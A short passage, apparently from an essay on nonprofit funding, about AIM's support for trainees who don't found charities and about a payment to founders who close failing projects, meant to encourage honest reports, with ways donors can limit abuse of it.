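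AIM has offered something similar to trainees who don't start a charity, including career advice, introductions to employers and sometimes a longer stipend. The payment doesn't measure anything, but it makes honest reports more likely. People could abuse it by starting weak projects and closing them for the money, or by leaving a good one too early. A donor can limit this by keeping the payment below what the founder would have earned by continuing, and by having someone outside the project check the explanation for its failure.
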